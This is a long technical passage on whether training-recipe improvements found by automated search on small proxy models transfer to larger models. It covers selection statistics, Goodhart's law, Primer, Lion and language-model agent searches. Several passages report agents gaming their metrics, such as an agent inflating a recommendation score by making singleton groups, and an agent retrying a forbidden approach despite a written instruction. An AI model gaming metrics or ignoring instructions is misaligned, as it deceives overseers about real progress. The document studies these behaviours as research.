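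QK-Norm, which normalizes the two sets of vectors that attention compares, is a newer candidate. It raised the average test score by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters with three seeds, and by 1.4 points at 3 billion with one seed. Gated attention, which adds a learned gate to the output of each attention head, has weaker support from the same experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested it only together with QK-Norm, at 1.2 billion parameters. The pair gained 0.3 points, which is within the noise and less than QK-Norm gained alone.

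### Checks for an architecture change

A change that adds parameters but hardly any computation, such as a mixture of experts, needs two baselines. One should use the same number of operations per token, to measure the saving in training compute. The other should have the same total number of parameters, to show whether the change is worth the memory it occupies. The experimenter has to match the chosen quantity at every model size. If a variant has 60 percent more parameters than its baseline at the smallest size but the same number at the largest, its advantage will seem to shrink with scale even if its real compute multiplier is constant.

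Training time needs to be measured separately, on the same kind of hardware and with the same division of work among processors as the large run. Operation counts leave out memory traffic and communication, which were the main sources of overhead in hyper-connections. If the first version is slow, it helps to estimate how fast optimized code could be before rejecting the change, since mHC became practical only after its code was optimized.

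When a signal can grow from layer to layer, depth affects training stability more than parameter count does. A narrow model with as many layers as the target is therefore a useful addition to the ladder. It should train at the planned peak learning rate for many thousands of steps, with more than one seed. The experimenter should log how much the network amplifies a signal between its first and last layers, because gradient size alone may not reveal instability. If a run diverges, repeating it with a properly scaled or lower learning rate helps show whether the architecture or the learning rate caused the problem.

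Any change that affects how tokens exchange information also needs ability tests at every model size. These can be simple lookup tasks that small models can handle, such as repeating a name that appeared once, far back in the text. Experimenters should increase the distance to the name up to the context length planned for the target model, and record the loss on late tokens of long documents separately from the average loss.

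Tasks with several dependent steps make small deficits easier to see. A model that completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time gets through 20 steps in 82 percent of attempts, but at 97 percent per step it succeeds in only 54 percent. A chain of lookups, in which each answer is the key to the next, is simple enough for a proxy model and can reveal such a difference long before the model can solve realistic problems.

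## What picking the best of many small runs does to the winner

People usually have a reason to expect an optimizer or layer to work before they test it, whereas an automated search keeps whatever scores best on the small-model proxy. A common worry is that this systematically favors tricks that work only at that scale. Part of the worry applies to any choice among noisy scores, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Whether the search favors such tricks for any further reason depends on how much they can raise the score and on how the proxy is designed.

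### Three parts of a score

Write a candidate's measured gain over the baseline as

y = t + s + e

Here t is the part that would also appear at the target scale, s is the part tied to the proxy's scale, and e is noise that differs from run to run. Repeating the run on the proxy reproduces s, but s is missing at the target scale. The search records only y.

Suppose that the three parts are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean zero across candidates. The expected transferable part of a candidate that scores y is then

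E[t | y] = y · var(t) / var(y)

where var(y) = var(t) + var(s) + var(e). The three parts share a high score in proportion to their variances, because the part that varies most is the likeliest cause of an unusual total.

Suppose a search covers 700 candidates and each of the three parts of the score y has a standard deviation of 1, in any unit of loss. The variance of y is then 3, so its standard deviation is 1.73. The best of 700 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.14 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 5.4 above the mean. On average, a third of that (1.8) transfers, a third is scale-specific, and a third is luck.

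Averaging eight runs per candidate cuts the noise variance, var(e), to 1/8, but 47 percent of the winner's expected gain is still scale-specific, and more repeats on the same proxy cannot lower that share.

| Search | Total runs | Winner's score | Transfers | Scale-specific | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 candidates, one run each | 700 | 5.43 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 700 candidates, eight runs each | 5,600 | 4.57 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0.27 |
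| 5,600 candidates, one run each | 5,600 | 6.42 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 |

Testing eight times as many candidates with the same total compute finds an equally good winner, but the winner's score is three times the gain that transfers, instead of about twice.

More search therefore still helps under these assumptions. With 7,000 candidates and one run each, the transferable gain is about 2.2. The fraction that transfers stays at one third regardless of the number of candidates, so someone who tries 7 edits should discount the best score by the same fraction as a program that tries 700. The winner of the 700 is also very likely to help at least slightly, since its transferable part has a less than 2 percent chance of being negative.

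Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average, because picking the highest favors estimates that are too high by chance. Their Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with a prior belief about how much the true values vary, which pulls extreme estimates back.

If the variances are the same for all candidates, this correction lowers every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice when some kinds of edit are more specific to the proxy than others. Suppose a new batch size scores 3 and a bug fix scores 2. Let var(t) and var(e) be 1 for both, and var(s) be 4 for batch sizes and 0.25 for bug fixes. The expected transferable gains are 3/6 = 0.5 for the batch size and 2/2.25 = 0.9 for the bug fix, so the bug fix is the better choice despite its lower score.

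The mean of t is rarely zero in practice, because most edits to a good recipe make it worse. If the average edit costs 1 at every scale, the formula becomes

E[t | y] = −1 + (y + 1) · var(t) / var(y)

With the variances from the first example, an edit that scores 0.5 then has an expected transferable effect of −0.5. Only edits that score above 2 are worth keeping, so a search that keeps every edit with a positive score would accept many harmful ones.

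*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this kind of threshold and tests the theory on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions for a task such as classifying questions. The loop scored them on a small set of examples and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored versions on 600 examples that the loop never used. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current version. Loops that selected on 16 examples ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the 600 unused examples. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

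The formula described this shrinkage well. Hu and Tang computed what fraction of a winner's measured advantage should be real, and their normal model missed the observed fraction by 0.06 on average. Using the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 0.03. But their held-out examples came from the same source as the selection examples, so the test covers noise but has no counterpart to s. Knowing how much a score is inflated helps to report a gain accurately, but finding a better recipe is harder, and corrected thresholds did not produce better final instructions than keeping every apparent improvement.

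### Noise in a real training run

nanochat's leaderboard shows how large e can be. For the record of early March 2026, Karpathy ran one command seven times on a 24-layer model. The CORE scores, which combine results on 22 tests, were 0.2512, 0.2537, 0.2549, 0.2568, 0.2573, 0.2584 and 0.2677. Their mean is 0.2571 and their standard deviation 0.0052. The threshold, GPT-2's score, is 0.2565. Four of the seven runs beat it and three did not, although the recipe was identical.

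With this much noise, the best of 700 edits that do nothing would score about 0.016 above the true mean. The next record, which added edits that an agent search had found on a 12-layer model, averaged 0.012 higher over five runs. With that averaging, the difference is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But in a search that scored each edit with a single CORE measurement, a useless edit could easily have shown a larger gain.

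Reliably detecting a CORE difference of 0.002 would take about 55 runs of each recipe, or roughly 220 hours on eight H100 processors. That is one reason to search on validation loss, which Karpathy describes as smoother and less noisy. The leaderboard lists only one validation value for the seven runs, so anyone running a search still has to measure the spread on their own proxy. Repeating the baseline especially often helps, because every comparison depends on it. Prime Intellect, which has run agent searches on a 124-million-parameter model, applied its own verification standard even to the public baseline.

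Repeats do not average out every kind of luck. Karpathy found that shuffling the training data could give slightly better results, and that the default order was among the unlucky ones. An edit that happens to suit the default order will keep its advantage in every repeat with that order, so the advantage is part of s. Random seeds, which set a model's starting values among other things, create the same problem if the search can edit them. Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on a small image-classification task and found that overall variation was modest but outliers far better than average were easy to find.

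### When a few tricks score very high

Normal distributions make enormous values practically impossible, but the measured gains from real tricks may not follow a normal distribution. A bug that leaks the next token to the model, or an edit that moves work outside the timed part of a run, can produce a larger measured gain than any genuine improvement.

Suppose t and e stay as before, but one candidate in 100 contains a trick that adds 10 to its proxy score and nothing at the target scale. For all others, s is zero. The standard deviation of s is still about 1, so the variances would look the same as before.

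| Candidates, one run each | Normal s: winner's score | Normal s: transfers | Rare tricks: winner's score | Rare tricks: transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 70 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 700 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| 7,000 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 13.4 | 1.7 |

Going from 7 candidates to 700 almost quintuples the winner's score but does not increase the gain that transfers to larger models. About seven of the 700 candidates contain the trick, so the search in effect chooses the best of those seven. At 7,000 candidates, about 70 contain it. The trick adds the same amount to each of their scores, so the search chooses among them on their other merits, and the transferable gain grows again.

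That recovery would not happen if a larger search could always find a larger trick. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting ever more strictly on the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value falls back to the average without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

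These results are versions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people optimize for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In its analysis, normally distributed errors weaken the link between measure and goal only slowly, but an error with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's can make measure and goal negatively correlated among the top candidates.

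Their simulation of a recommender system resembles the tuning of a proxy. It has one setting, which controls how quickly the system adjusts to a user. The measure is the same as the goal except that it underestimates how strongly past recommendations change what the user wants. Across 100,000 random settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but picking the setting with the best measure still gave a poor result. That setting was 0.19 and scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal was 0.31 and scored 56,539.

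El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if goal and error both follow power laws and t has the heavier tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the very best candidates. Large real gains do occur. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent improved an unusual image classifier through about 100 experiments. Accuracy on the first dataset rose by 27 percentage points, and about 80 percent of that gain came from one early edit that added the feed-forward layers found in ordinary transformers. An extremely high score may come from adding a standard component that was missing or from a bug, so someone should read the code before trusting the score.

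The parts may also depend on each other. Some edits improve performance on the proxy but hurt it at the target scale, as when a search shrinks the model to fit more updates into five minutes. The expected transferable part is then y·cov(t, y)/var(y), and the covariance can be negative. If s has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with t, var(y) is again 3 and the winner of 700 again scores 5.4, but its expected effect at the target scale is now −0.9. All the distributions here are normal, so harmful selection does not require heavy tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case with dependent parts in which, contrary to the usual intuition, a lighter-tailed error makes the goal collapse sooner.

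*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes ordinary regression to the mean from "extremal" Goodhart, in which strong optimization reaches candidates where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. A proxy that predicts the target well for recipes close to the standard one may predict it poorly for the unusual recipes that hundreds of accumulated edits produce, and data on ordinary recipes would not reveal the problem.

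It is still unknown how heavy the tails are for training recipes. Kwa and colleagues could study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, by sampling tens of thousands of texts, and they found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. But for recipes, separating t from s requires training many candidates at the target scale as well as at the small one.

### Proxy designs that invite tricks

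The variance of s depends partly on choices the experimenter makes before the search, of which a short time limit is probably the most important. The documentation for autoresearch, Karpathy's public code for agent search, lists as an advantage that the search finds the best model the user's own hardware can train in five minutes, and as a drawback that results from different hardware are not comparable. The score therefore rewards changes that suit the time limit, which may not help someone who wants to train a larger model.

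Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. A processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second completes 1.2 × 10^17 in five minutes, enough to train a 100-million-parameter model on about 200 million tokens, or 2 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute suits a model of about 32 million parameters. A search that starts from the larger model can therefore gain by shrinking it, or by making it learn faster in the first few hundred updates at the expense of later progress. Each such edit also changes the conditions of the comparison. For example, cutting the parameters by 30 percent allows 43 percent more tokens, which roughly doubles the number of tokens per parameter.

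Under the time limit, a speedup specific to one type of processor also lowers the loss, so the search log does not distinguish a faster memory layout from a better learning rule. Recording the loss at a fixed number of tokens as well as at a fixed time would separate many of these speedups from improvements in learning.

Inherited settings, which matter most on very small models, also add to s. A candidate that happens to suit the current learning rate keeps that advantage in every repeat but mostly loses it once someone retunes both recipes at a larger model size.

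Reusing a validation set matters most when the set is small. The large gaps that Hu and Tang measured came from sets of 16 examples, each marked right or wrong. Language-model searches usually average the loss over millions of tokens. If the difference in loss between two recipes had a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens, and tokens were independent, 10 million tokens would give a standard error of 0.00016. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so the true error is larger, but it need not be the main problem. Narrow validation text is a bigger concern, because an edit that suits one kind of web page will also do well on new pages of the same kind.

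Greedy keep-or-discard rules make noise look like progress. Suppose a search tests 700 useless edits once each and never reruns the current best. On average, about six of them will reach the lowest loss so far by luck, and the log will show each as an accepted improvement in a steadily falling loss. The misleadingly low loss then makes later edits harder to accept, including good ones. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It may protect a search from some harmful edits, but it may also preserve a recipe that won by luck.

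Agents add errors of their own. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe more than 220 experiments on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. One agent spent five experiments in a row on changes that moved the score by no more than 0.008, which was within the noise. Agents also retested ideas that had already failed, and one tried 100-round training at least six times despite a written instruction not to. Each retest is another chance to pass by luck. An edit with a 10 percent chance of a false pass on each test has a 47 percent chance of passing at least once in six independent tries.

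For the system with the more expensive runs, Chandran and colleagues required each new score to beat the old one by a minimum percentage. This filters out small lucky gains, but a trick that works only at the tested scale will still pass if it reliably adds more than the margin. In the other system, an agent raised its main score, the similarity of books within a group, by creating more groups until many contained a single book. The team had to add a limit and another metric. No run met all three usability criteria at once.

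### Why automated finds may still transfer

The formula depends on both which edits a search proposes and how it selects them. Agents draw heavily on published work, and many published methods have already worked in larger models, which raises the average of t before any selection. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, examined the public NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants in the speedrun try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Four records credited an agent alongside a person, and METR classified all four ideas as imported or adapted. Prime Intellect also found that its agents could not propose genuinely new optimizer ideas when it required novelty.

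Choices about well-known methods can still fail to transfer. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied tuned three standard regularization methods on a model with 5.8 million parameters, and all three choices reversed on a model with 22 million. Removing drop-path, which randomly skips layers during training, raised accuracy by 0.46 points on the small model and lowered it by 0.60 points on the larger one. Mixup, which blends training images, and label smoothing, which softens the correct answers, hurt the small model and helped the larger one. The dataset also changed, from 10 classes to 100, so size may not be the cause, but the choices did depend on the proxy. The agent did not recheck them until a person told it to retune.

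Small gains can also come from general mechanisms. One agent in the NanoGPT speedrun found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a mistake that people had missed for months. Fixing this kind of bug could help at any size, and so could preventing wasted computation or correcting a badly scaled initialization. Such explanations are useful as a prior only if someone states them before seeing the result at a larger scale, because agents can write a plausible explanation for almost any edit that scored well.

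The strongest reply is that people have always selected on small runs too. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors in the speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of the earliest introduced Muon, which developers later used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So selection on a 124-million-parameter model produced at least one method that works in models thousands of times larger.

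METR also points out that such a history includes only successful ideas and that a model this small may differ greatly from a frontier model. One success among 77 records is weak evidence of how many others would transfer. People also apply filters that a bare search lacks. For instance, nanochat's maintainers accept a change only if it is principled enough to work at other depths, and may reject one that makes the code too complicated. An automated search can use similar filters, but it won't if its only instruction is to lower one number. Automated searches that don't use an agent can also overfit, as the evolutionary search that produced Lion did on its proxy tasks.

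These replies weaken the claim that automated search is uniquely biased. Under the normal model, automation raises the winner's score without changing the fraction that transfers. A stronger case against automated search would need evidence that agents propose edits with more scale-specific variation than people do, or that the effects of tricks have heavy tails that only large searches reach.

### Telling bias from ordinary shrinkage

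A smaller gain at the target scale is not in itself evidence of bias. In the example with 700 candidates, the winner scores 5.4 in the search. Ordinary shrinkage predicts that it will score about 3.6 in fresh runs on the same proxy, because part of the 5.4 was luck, and about 1.8 in runs at the target scale.

To detect a loss beyond shrinkage, the experimenter needs target-scale results for the winners and for a random sample of all candidates, including rejected ones. The sample shows how the gain at the target scale depends on the gain in fresh proxy runs. If the winners fall on the same line as the sample, shrinkage explains their losses. If they fall clearly below it, strong selection has picked candidates for which the proxy is less reliable. The experimenter also needs to retune both the baseline and the candidate recipes at the target scale, because settings that transfer badly would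 also pull the winners below the line.

This test needs more than one winner. In the example, candidates with the same fresh proxy score still differ in transferable gain, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a single winner could easily gain 1.1 instead of 1.8 by chance. The average of 20 winners from separate searches would have a standard error of about 0.16, before adding the noise of the target-scale runs, and could reveal a shortfall of 0.7.

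Experimenters can also test whether more search finds disproportionately more tricks by varying the number of candidates. They can draw random groups of 7, 70 and 700 from one search log and train the winner of each group at the target scale. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, the fraction of the gain that transfers stays at one third as the groups grow. In the example with rare tricks, it falls from 36 percent to 13 percent and then to 8 percent. A falling fraction would support the claim, and a flat one would count against it.

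To compare agents with people, we need changes that produced similar gains in fresh runs on the same proxy, and a count of how many ideas each side tried. Public leaderboards cannot supply that count because they omit the failures. The target-scale results must also stay out of the search, or the agent will select on them too. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes the same separation for automated research in general, with an easily measured signal to guide the search and protected validation to decide what counts as a discovery. It predicts that this will produce fewer false discoveries than reporting the score that researchers optimized. For training recipes, the protected validation can be runs at a held-out scale.

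## Evolutionary and neural architecture search: what held at larger scale

Between 2017 and 2023, several groups ran automated searches that assembled network designs or optimizers from small parts and scored them on small models. Other researchers have since tested the winners on larger models or against stronger baselines. The two most instructive examples are Primer, a modified transformer, and Lion, an optimizer.

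### Small proxies for image classifiers

Early neural architecture search mostly designed image classifiers, usually for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes. Training every candidate on ImageNet would have taken too long, so researchers searched on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny photos in ten classes. They looked for a good cell, a small group of layers, and built each network by stacking copies of it. During the search they stacked fewer copies and trained for about 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 600. They then used the winning cell in a deeper and wider network for ImageNet. Even with these shortcuts, the evolutionary search that produced AmoebaNet took 3,150 GPU-days.

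To test how well such proxies rank networks, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (*EcoNAS*, 2020) trained 50 randomly generated networks in full on CIFAR-10 and again under 200 settings that used less compute. They compared each setting's ranking with the ranking from full training by rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Setting | Starting channels (width) | Image size | Epochs | Copies per stack | Rank correlation with full training |
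|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 36 | 32 × 32 | 600 | 6 | – |
| NASNet's proxy | 36 | 32 × 32 | 20 | 2 | 0.65 |
| AmoebaNet's proxy | 24 | 32 × 32 | 25 | 2 | 0.70 |
| EcoNAS's proxy | 8 | 8 × 8 | 60 | 6 | 0.85 |

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a proxy with a rank correlation of 0.65 puts a random pair of networks in the right order about 73 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent at 0.85. The third proxy also used less compute, taking 8 GPU-days with the same search algorithm, compared with 21 for NASNet's proxy.

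Narrowing the networks did little harm to the ranking and often improved it, perhaps because narrow networks overfit less. Shortening the training was riskier. In one pair of full-size networks, the first scored lower than the second after 30 epochs (82.4 versus 86.2 percent) but higher after 600 (95.3 versus 94.6 percent).

The 0.85 figure is probably somewhat too high, because Zhou and colleagues chose that setting from 200 using the same 50 networks, although some checks with 100 networks gave similar results. The ranking of a search's top candidates is probably even less reliable. NASNet's developers retrained the top 250 candidates before choosing one.

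The ranking of designs changed again between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues list published results on both datasets for six searched designs. AmoebaNet-A had the highest error of the six on CIFAR-10 (3.34 percent) but the second lowest on ImageNet (25.5 percent). AmoebaNet-B had the lowest error on CIFAR-10 (2.55 percent), but its ImageNet error was half a percentage point higher than AmoebaNet-A's. The networks differ somewhat in size and training, so the change of dataset may not explain the whole reversal.

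### Primer: two changes out of many

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for a better language model at a much lower level than cells. Each candidate was a program that defined one transformer block using basic operations, such as adding, taking a logarithm or multiplying matrices. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could combine them to build it. Of random programs as long as a transformer's, 78 percent became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the search started from copies of the ordinary transformer.

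The search kept a population of 100 programs. At each step it drew ten at random, copied the best one, made a random edit such as inserting or deleting an instruction, and trained the result. Each candidate had about 35 million parameters and trained on sequences of 64 tokens for at most seven hours on one chip. At four points during training, only the better half continued, which cut the average training time to 1.1 hours. After the search had tried about 25,000 candidates, So and colleagues retrained the best 100 to pick the winner.

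So and colleagues corrected a flaw in an earlier search by scoring candidates after a fixed amount of computing time instead of a fixed number of training steps. The earlier search's winner, the Evolved Transformer, was deep and slow. When they retested it at 110 million parameters, it beat the original transformer at equal steps but was less compute-efficient, with a compute multiplier of 0.89 to 0.98.

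The winning program differed from the transformer in at least seven ways, and two accounted for most of the gain. One was squared ReLU. The feed-forward layers had used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the new version also squares the positive ones, so −2, 1 and 3 become 0, 1 and 9. The other was a depthwise convolution in attention, applied to the queries, keys and values (the vectors that attention compares and combines). It replaces each number x_t in the vector for token t with a weighted sum over three neighboring tokens:

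y_t = w₀·x_t + w₁·x_(t−1) + w₂·x_(t−2)

Every position in the vector has its own three weights, which the model learns. This gives attention direct information about the immediately preceding tokens.

The researchers dropped one change from the winning program because it stopped helping at larger sizes. It made the feed-forward layers 12 times as wide as the rest of the model, instead of 4 times. At 35 million parameters, in two codebases, adding this change to a plain transformer improved results and removing it from Primer worsened them. The researchers also dropped learned scaling factors in attention that worked only when every sequence had the same length, as in the proxy.

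So and colleagues tested the remaining design at up to 1.9 billion parameters with settings tuned for the ordinary transformer, which should favor the baseline. The results still depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The baseline in the last column below is a transformer with RMSNorm and gated feed-forward layers, which is closer to today's standard. Except for the 2.0 result, the figures in that column compare how much compute each design needs to match the original transformer's final loss.

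| Parameters and data | Multiplier over the original transformer | Multiplier over the improved transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million, the search task | 1.7–2.1 | 1.3–1.5 |
| 110 million, web text | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 110 million, books | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 537 million, web text | 4.2 | 1.2, or 2.0 at a lower loss |
| 1.9 billion, web text and other data | About 3, over a version with GELU | Not tested |

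The factor of 4.2 comes more from the weak baseline than from Primer, because the improved transformer alone needed 3.4 times less compute than the original. Long training also inflates it. These runs used about a trillion tokens, roughly 1,900 per parameter, and by then the loss hardly falls. After equally long runs, Primer's loss was only 0.027 lower than the improved transformer's, yet Primer had reached the improved transformer's final loss with half the compute. So and colleagues acknowledge that training a fixed-size baseline for longer than necessary can exaggerate such savings.

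The Primer paper's best evidence on scaling comes from models of 23 to 385 million parameters, with the best size chosen for each compute budget. The loss curves of the different designs were roughly parallel, so the factor by which Primer reduced compute stayed about constant. The savings that the paper describes as growing with compute are, in this case, the absolute amount saved. Over that range, Primer's gain seems to hold as models grow, though it is smaller than the headline numbers suggest. It may also depend on the task. In a model that fills in missing text, a Primer decoder barely improved on the stronger baseline, with a loss of 1.787 against 1.792.

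Squared ReLU is the part that has lasted in its original form. nanochat and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models use it, though Llama-style models use SwiGLU. Neither nanochat nor Nemotron-4 has the convolution in its attention layers, but similar short convolutions appear in some newer layers that replace ordinary attention, such as Gated DeltaNet.

### How evolution found Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023) applied the same kind of search to optimizers. Each candidate was a short program that took the weights, gradient and learning rate and returned an update. It could store two extra variables, as AdamW does, and choose from about 45 mathematical functions. Good programs are very rare in this space. The best of 2 million random ones was far worse than AdamW, so evolution started from AdamW.

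The search kept 1,000 programs at a time. At each step, it picked two at random, copied the better one, inserted, deleted or altered one statement in the copy, and discarded the oldest program. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because it skipped programs that computed the same thing as an earlier one.

The proxies were tiny even for the time. The language model had two layers, a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens, or about a million parameters. The image model had three layers and trained on a tenth of ImageNet. Each run took at most 20 minutes on one chip. A target task could be more than 10,000 times larger than its proxy.

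To see whether the programs would transfer, the researchers also tested the best ones during the search on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point the score on the larger task began to get worse while the proxy score kept improving, which they call meta-overfitting. This began after 15 percent of the run in one search and after 90 percent in another. About half of the 50 searches reached this point early, and those that reached it later tended to find programs that did better on the larger task.

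This is worse than ordinary shrinkage, where gains get smaller at larger scale but a longer search still helps. Here, the later edits must have improved performance on the proxy while reducing it on the larger task.

The remedy was funnel selection, in which programs that did well on the proxy went on to a task 10 times larger, and those that beat the baseline there went on to one 100 times larger. The researchers then simplified the remaining programs, partly by hand. About 70 percent of the statements in evolved programs had no effect on the output. In the program that became Lion, they also removed an arcsine and a clipping step, because results were just as good without them. Another part of that program divided a number by the square root of its square, which just gives its sign.

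### Lion's update rule

For each weight θ, Lion stores one running average m of past gradients. With gradient g, learning rate η and weight decay λ, step t is:

c_t = β₁·m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)·g_t

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − η·(sign(c_t) + λ·θ_(t−1))

m_t = β₂·m_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·g_t

The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves up or down by exactly η. Suppose the stored average m is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.3. Then c = 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012, so the weight goes up by η, while m falls only to 0.0168. The current gradient can therefore determine the direction of one step without erasing the average of earlier gradients. Versions that used a single β to compute both c and m did worse than AdamW on image classification.

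Lion saves memory by storing one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. Its updates are larger, so it needs a learning rate roughly ten times lower and a correspondingly higher weight decay.

### Lion's later record

The original experiments already suggested that Lion's advantage might not hold at larger scale. On two small text datasets, Lion's speedup over AdamW was 1.5 to 1.6 times at 336 million parameters, and on one of them it rose to 2 times at 731 million. Chen, Liang and colleagues then trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from a much larger dataset. Lion's loss matched that of Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, throughout training. Lion scored slightly higher on question-answering and similar tests, but its inventors considered the loss arguably the more reliable measure.

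Independent tests of Lion were less favorable. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tried it in existing training recipes for BERT and T5, two older language models. BERT training sometimes broke down numerically. With T5, Lion diverged at higher learning rates or did poorly until the researchers scaled its updates to the size of the weights, as they did for AdamW. Another comparison, summarized in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025), found little difference between Lion, Adam and several other optimizers on models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

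The two large optimizer benchmarks of 2025 showed a decline with size. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Lion fell further behind AdamW as models grew, and they left it out of their 1.2-billion-parameter runs. Semenov and colleagues saw the advantage of sign-based methods disappear:

| Parameters | Batch size in tokens | Lion compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 16,000 | Worse |
| 124 million | 131,000 | Better in short runs |
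| 124 million | 262,000 | At least as good, even in a long run |
| 720 million | 1 million | Worse |

Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient and makes Lion sensitive to noise, so Lion should do better with large batches. It did at 124 million parameters, but at 720 million it fell behind even though the batch was larger, so batch size does not explain the decline.

Poorly scaled settings might explain some of the fading of Lion's gain, as they did for Muon. Semenov and colleagues had to halve Lion's peak learning rate when they moved from 124 to 210 million parameters, and at 124 million a longer warmup was enough to put Lion ahead of AdamW. However, they did retune the learning rate on the largest model. Neither benchmark swept Lion's settings above a billion parameters, so the evidence that its gain fades is good but not conclusive.

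Data repetition is another plausible explanation. Chen, Liang and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise that reduces overfitting. An image model trained with Lion had a higher training loss than one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was 2 points more accurate on new images. Strong data augmentation, which also reduces overfitting, cut that lead to 0.65 points. These models saw every image 300 times, whereas a large language model sees most of its text once or a few times, so it has little overfitting to prevent. This would also explain why Lion's language gains appeared on small datasets and vanished on a huge one. In the search itself, proxies with less data also tended to produce optimizers with stronger protection against overfitting.

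The sign update also appears in newer work. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that another evolutionary search found it independently, and treats this as further evidence that sign-based updates are effective. But that search trained each candidate for only 500 steps. Both searches used short, small runs, and may have found the sign update simply because it suits such runs. *OLion* (2026) combines the sign with Muon's orthogonalization and reports a lower loss than AdamW, Lion and Muon at up to 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained with default settings on 32 billion tokens, fewer than 5 per parameter, so the comparison has the weaknesses that inflated earlier claims for new optimizers.

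### What staged selection caught and what it missed

Testing on larger tasks caught designs that fail at scales just above the proxy. The funnel filtered out optimizers that had overfitted to 20-minute runs, and tests on larger models showed that the benefit of Primer's extra-wide feed-forward layers did not carry over. Repeating the test at 35 million parameters could not have shown this, because the wide layers had passed in both codebases at that size.

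A slow decline is harder to catch. The funnel tested only whether a program beat the baseline at 10 and 100 times the proxy's scale. Suppose a change has a multiplier of 1.5 on the proxy, and the multiplier shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase until it reaches 1 at 10,000 times. It would be 1.36 at the first stage and 1.22 at the second, so the change would pass both but give no benefit at the target scale. Those numbers show the decline, but a pass-or-fail rule doesn't take it into account. Lion's record at larger sizes fits this pattern.

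The stages also could not show whether a gain depended on something that stayed the same in all of them. Chen, Liang and colleagues made the tasks larger by increasing model size and training steps. If part of Lion's gain came from repeated data, more steps on the same data would have preserved it at every stage. Similarly, Primer's hurdles compared candidates after increasing training time, but always at 35 million parameters, so the wide layers passed every hurdle and people found the problem afterwards.

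Larger tests also take a lot of compute, which limits what researchers can learn from them. Primer's whole search took about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, while the baseline alone in the 1.9-billion-parameter comparison took 3 × 10^22. At that size, So and colleagues tested the remaining changes only together, so the threefold saving in compute does not show whether squared ReLU and the convolution each kept their gains.

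## Language-model agents: what held at larger scale

Agent searches are newer than the searches that produced Primer and Lion, and researchers have tested few of the improvements they found on larger models. When they did, they often also changed the dataset, the number of tokens per parameter or the scoring. The results range from a gain that clearly carried over to one too small to distinguish from noise.

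### From 12 layers to 24 in nanochat

In March 2026, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 edits to nanochat on a 12-layer model and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied all the kept edits to a 24-layer model, which has about 6.6 times as many parameters and needs about 44 times the compute at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

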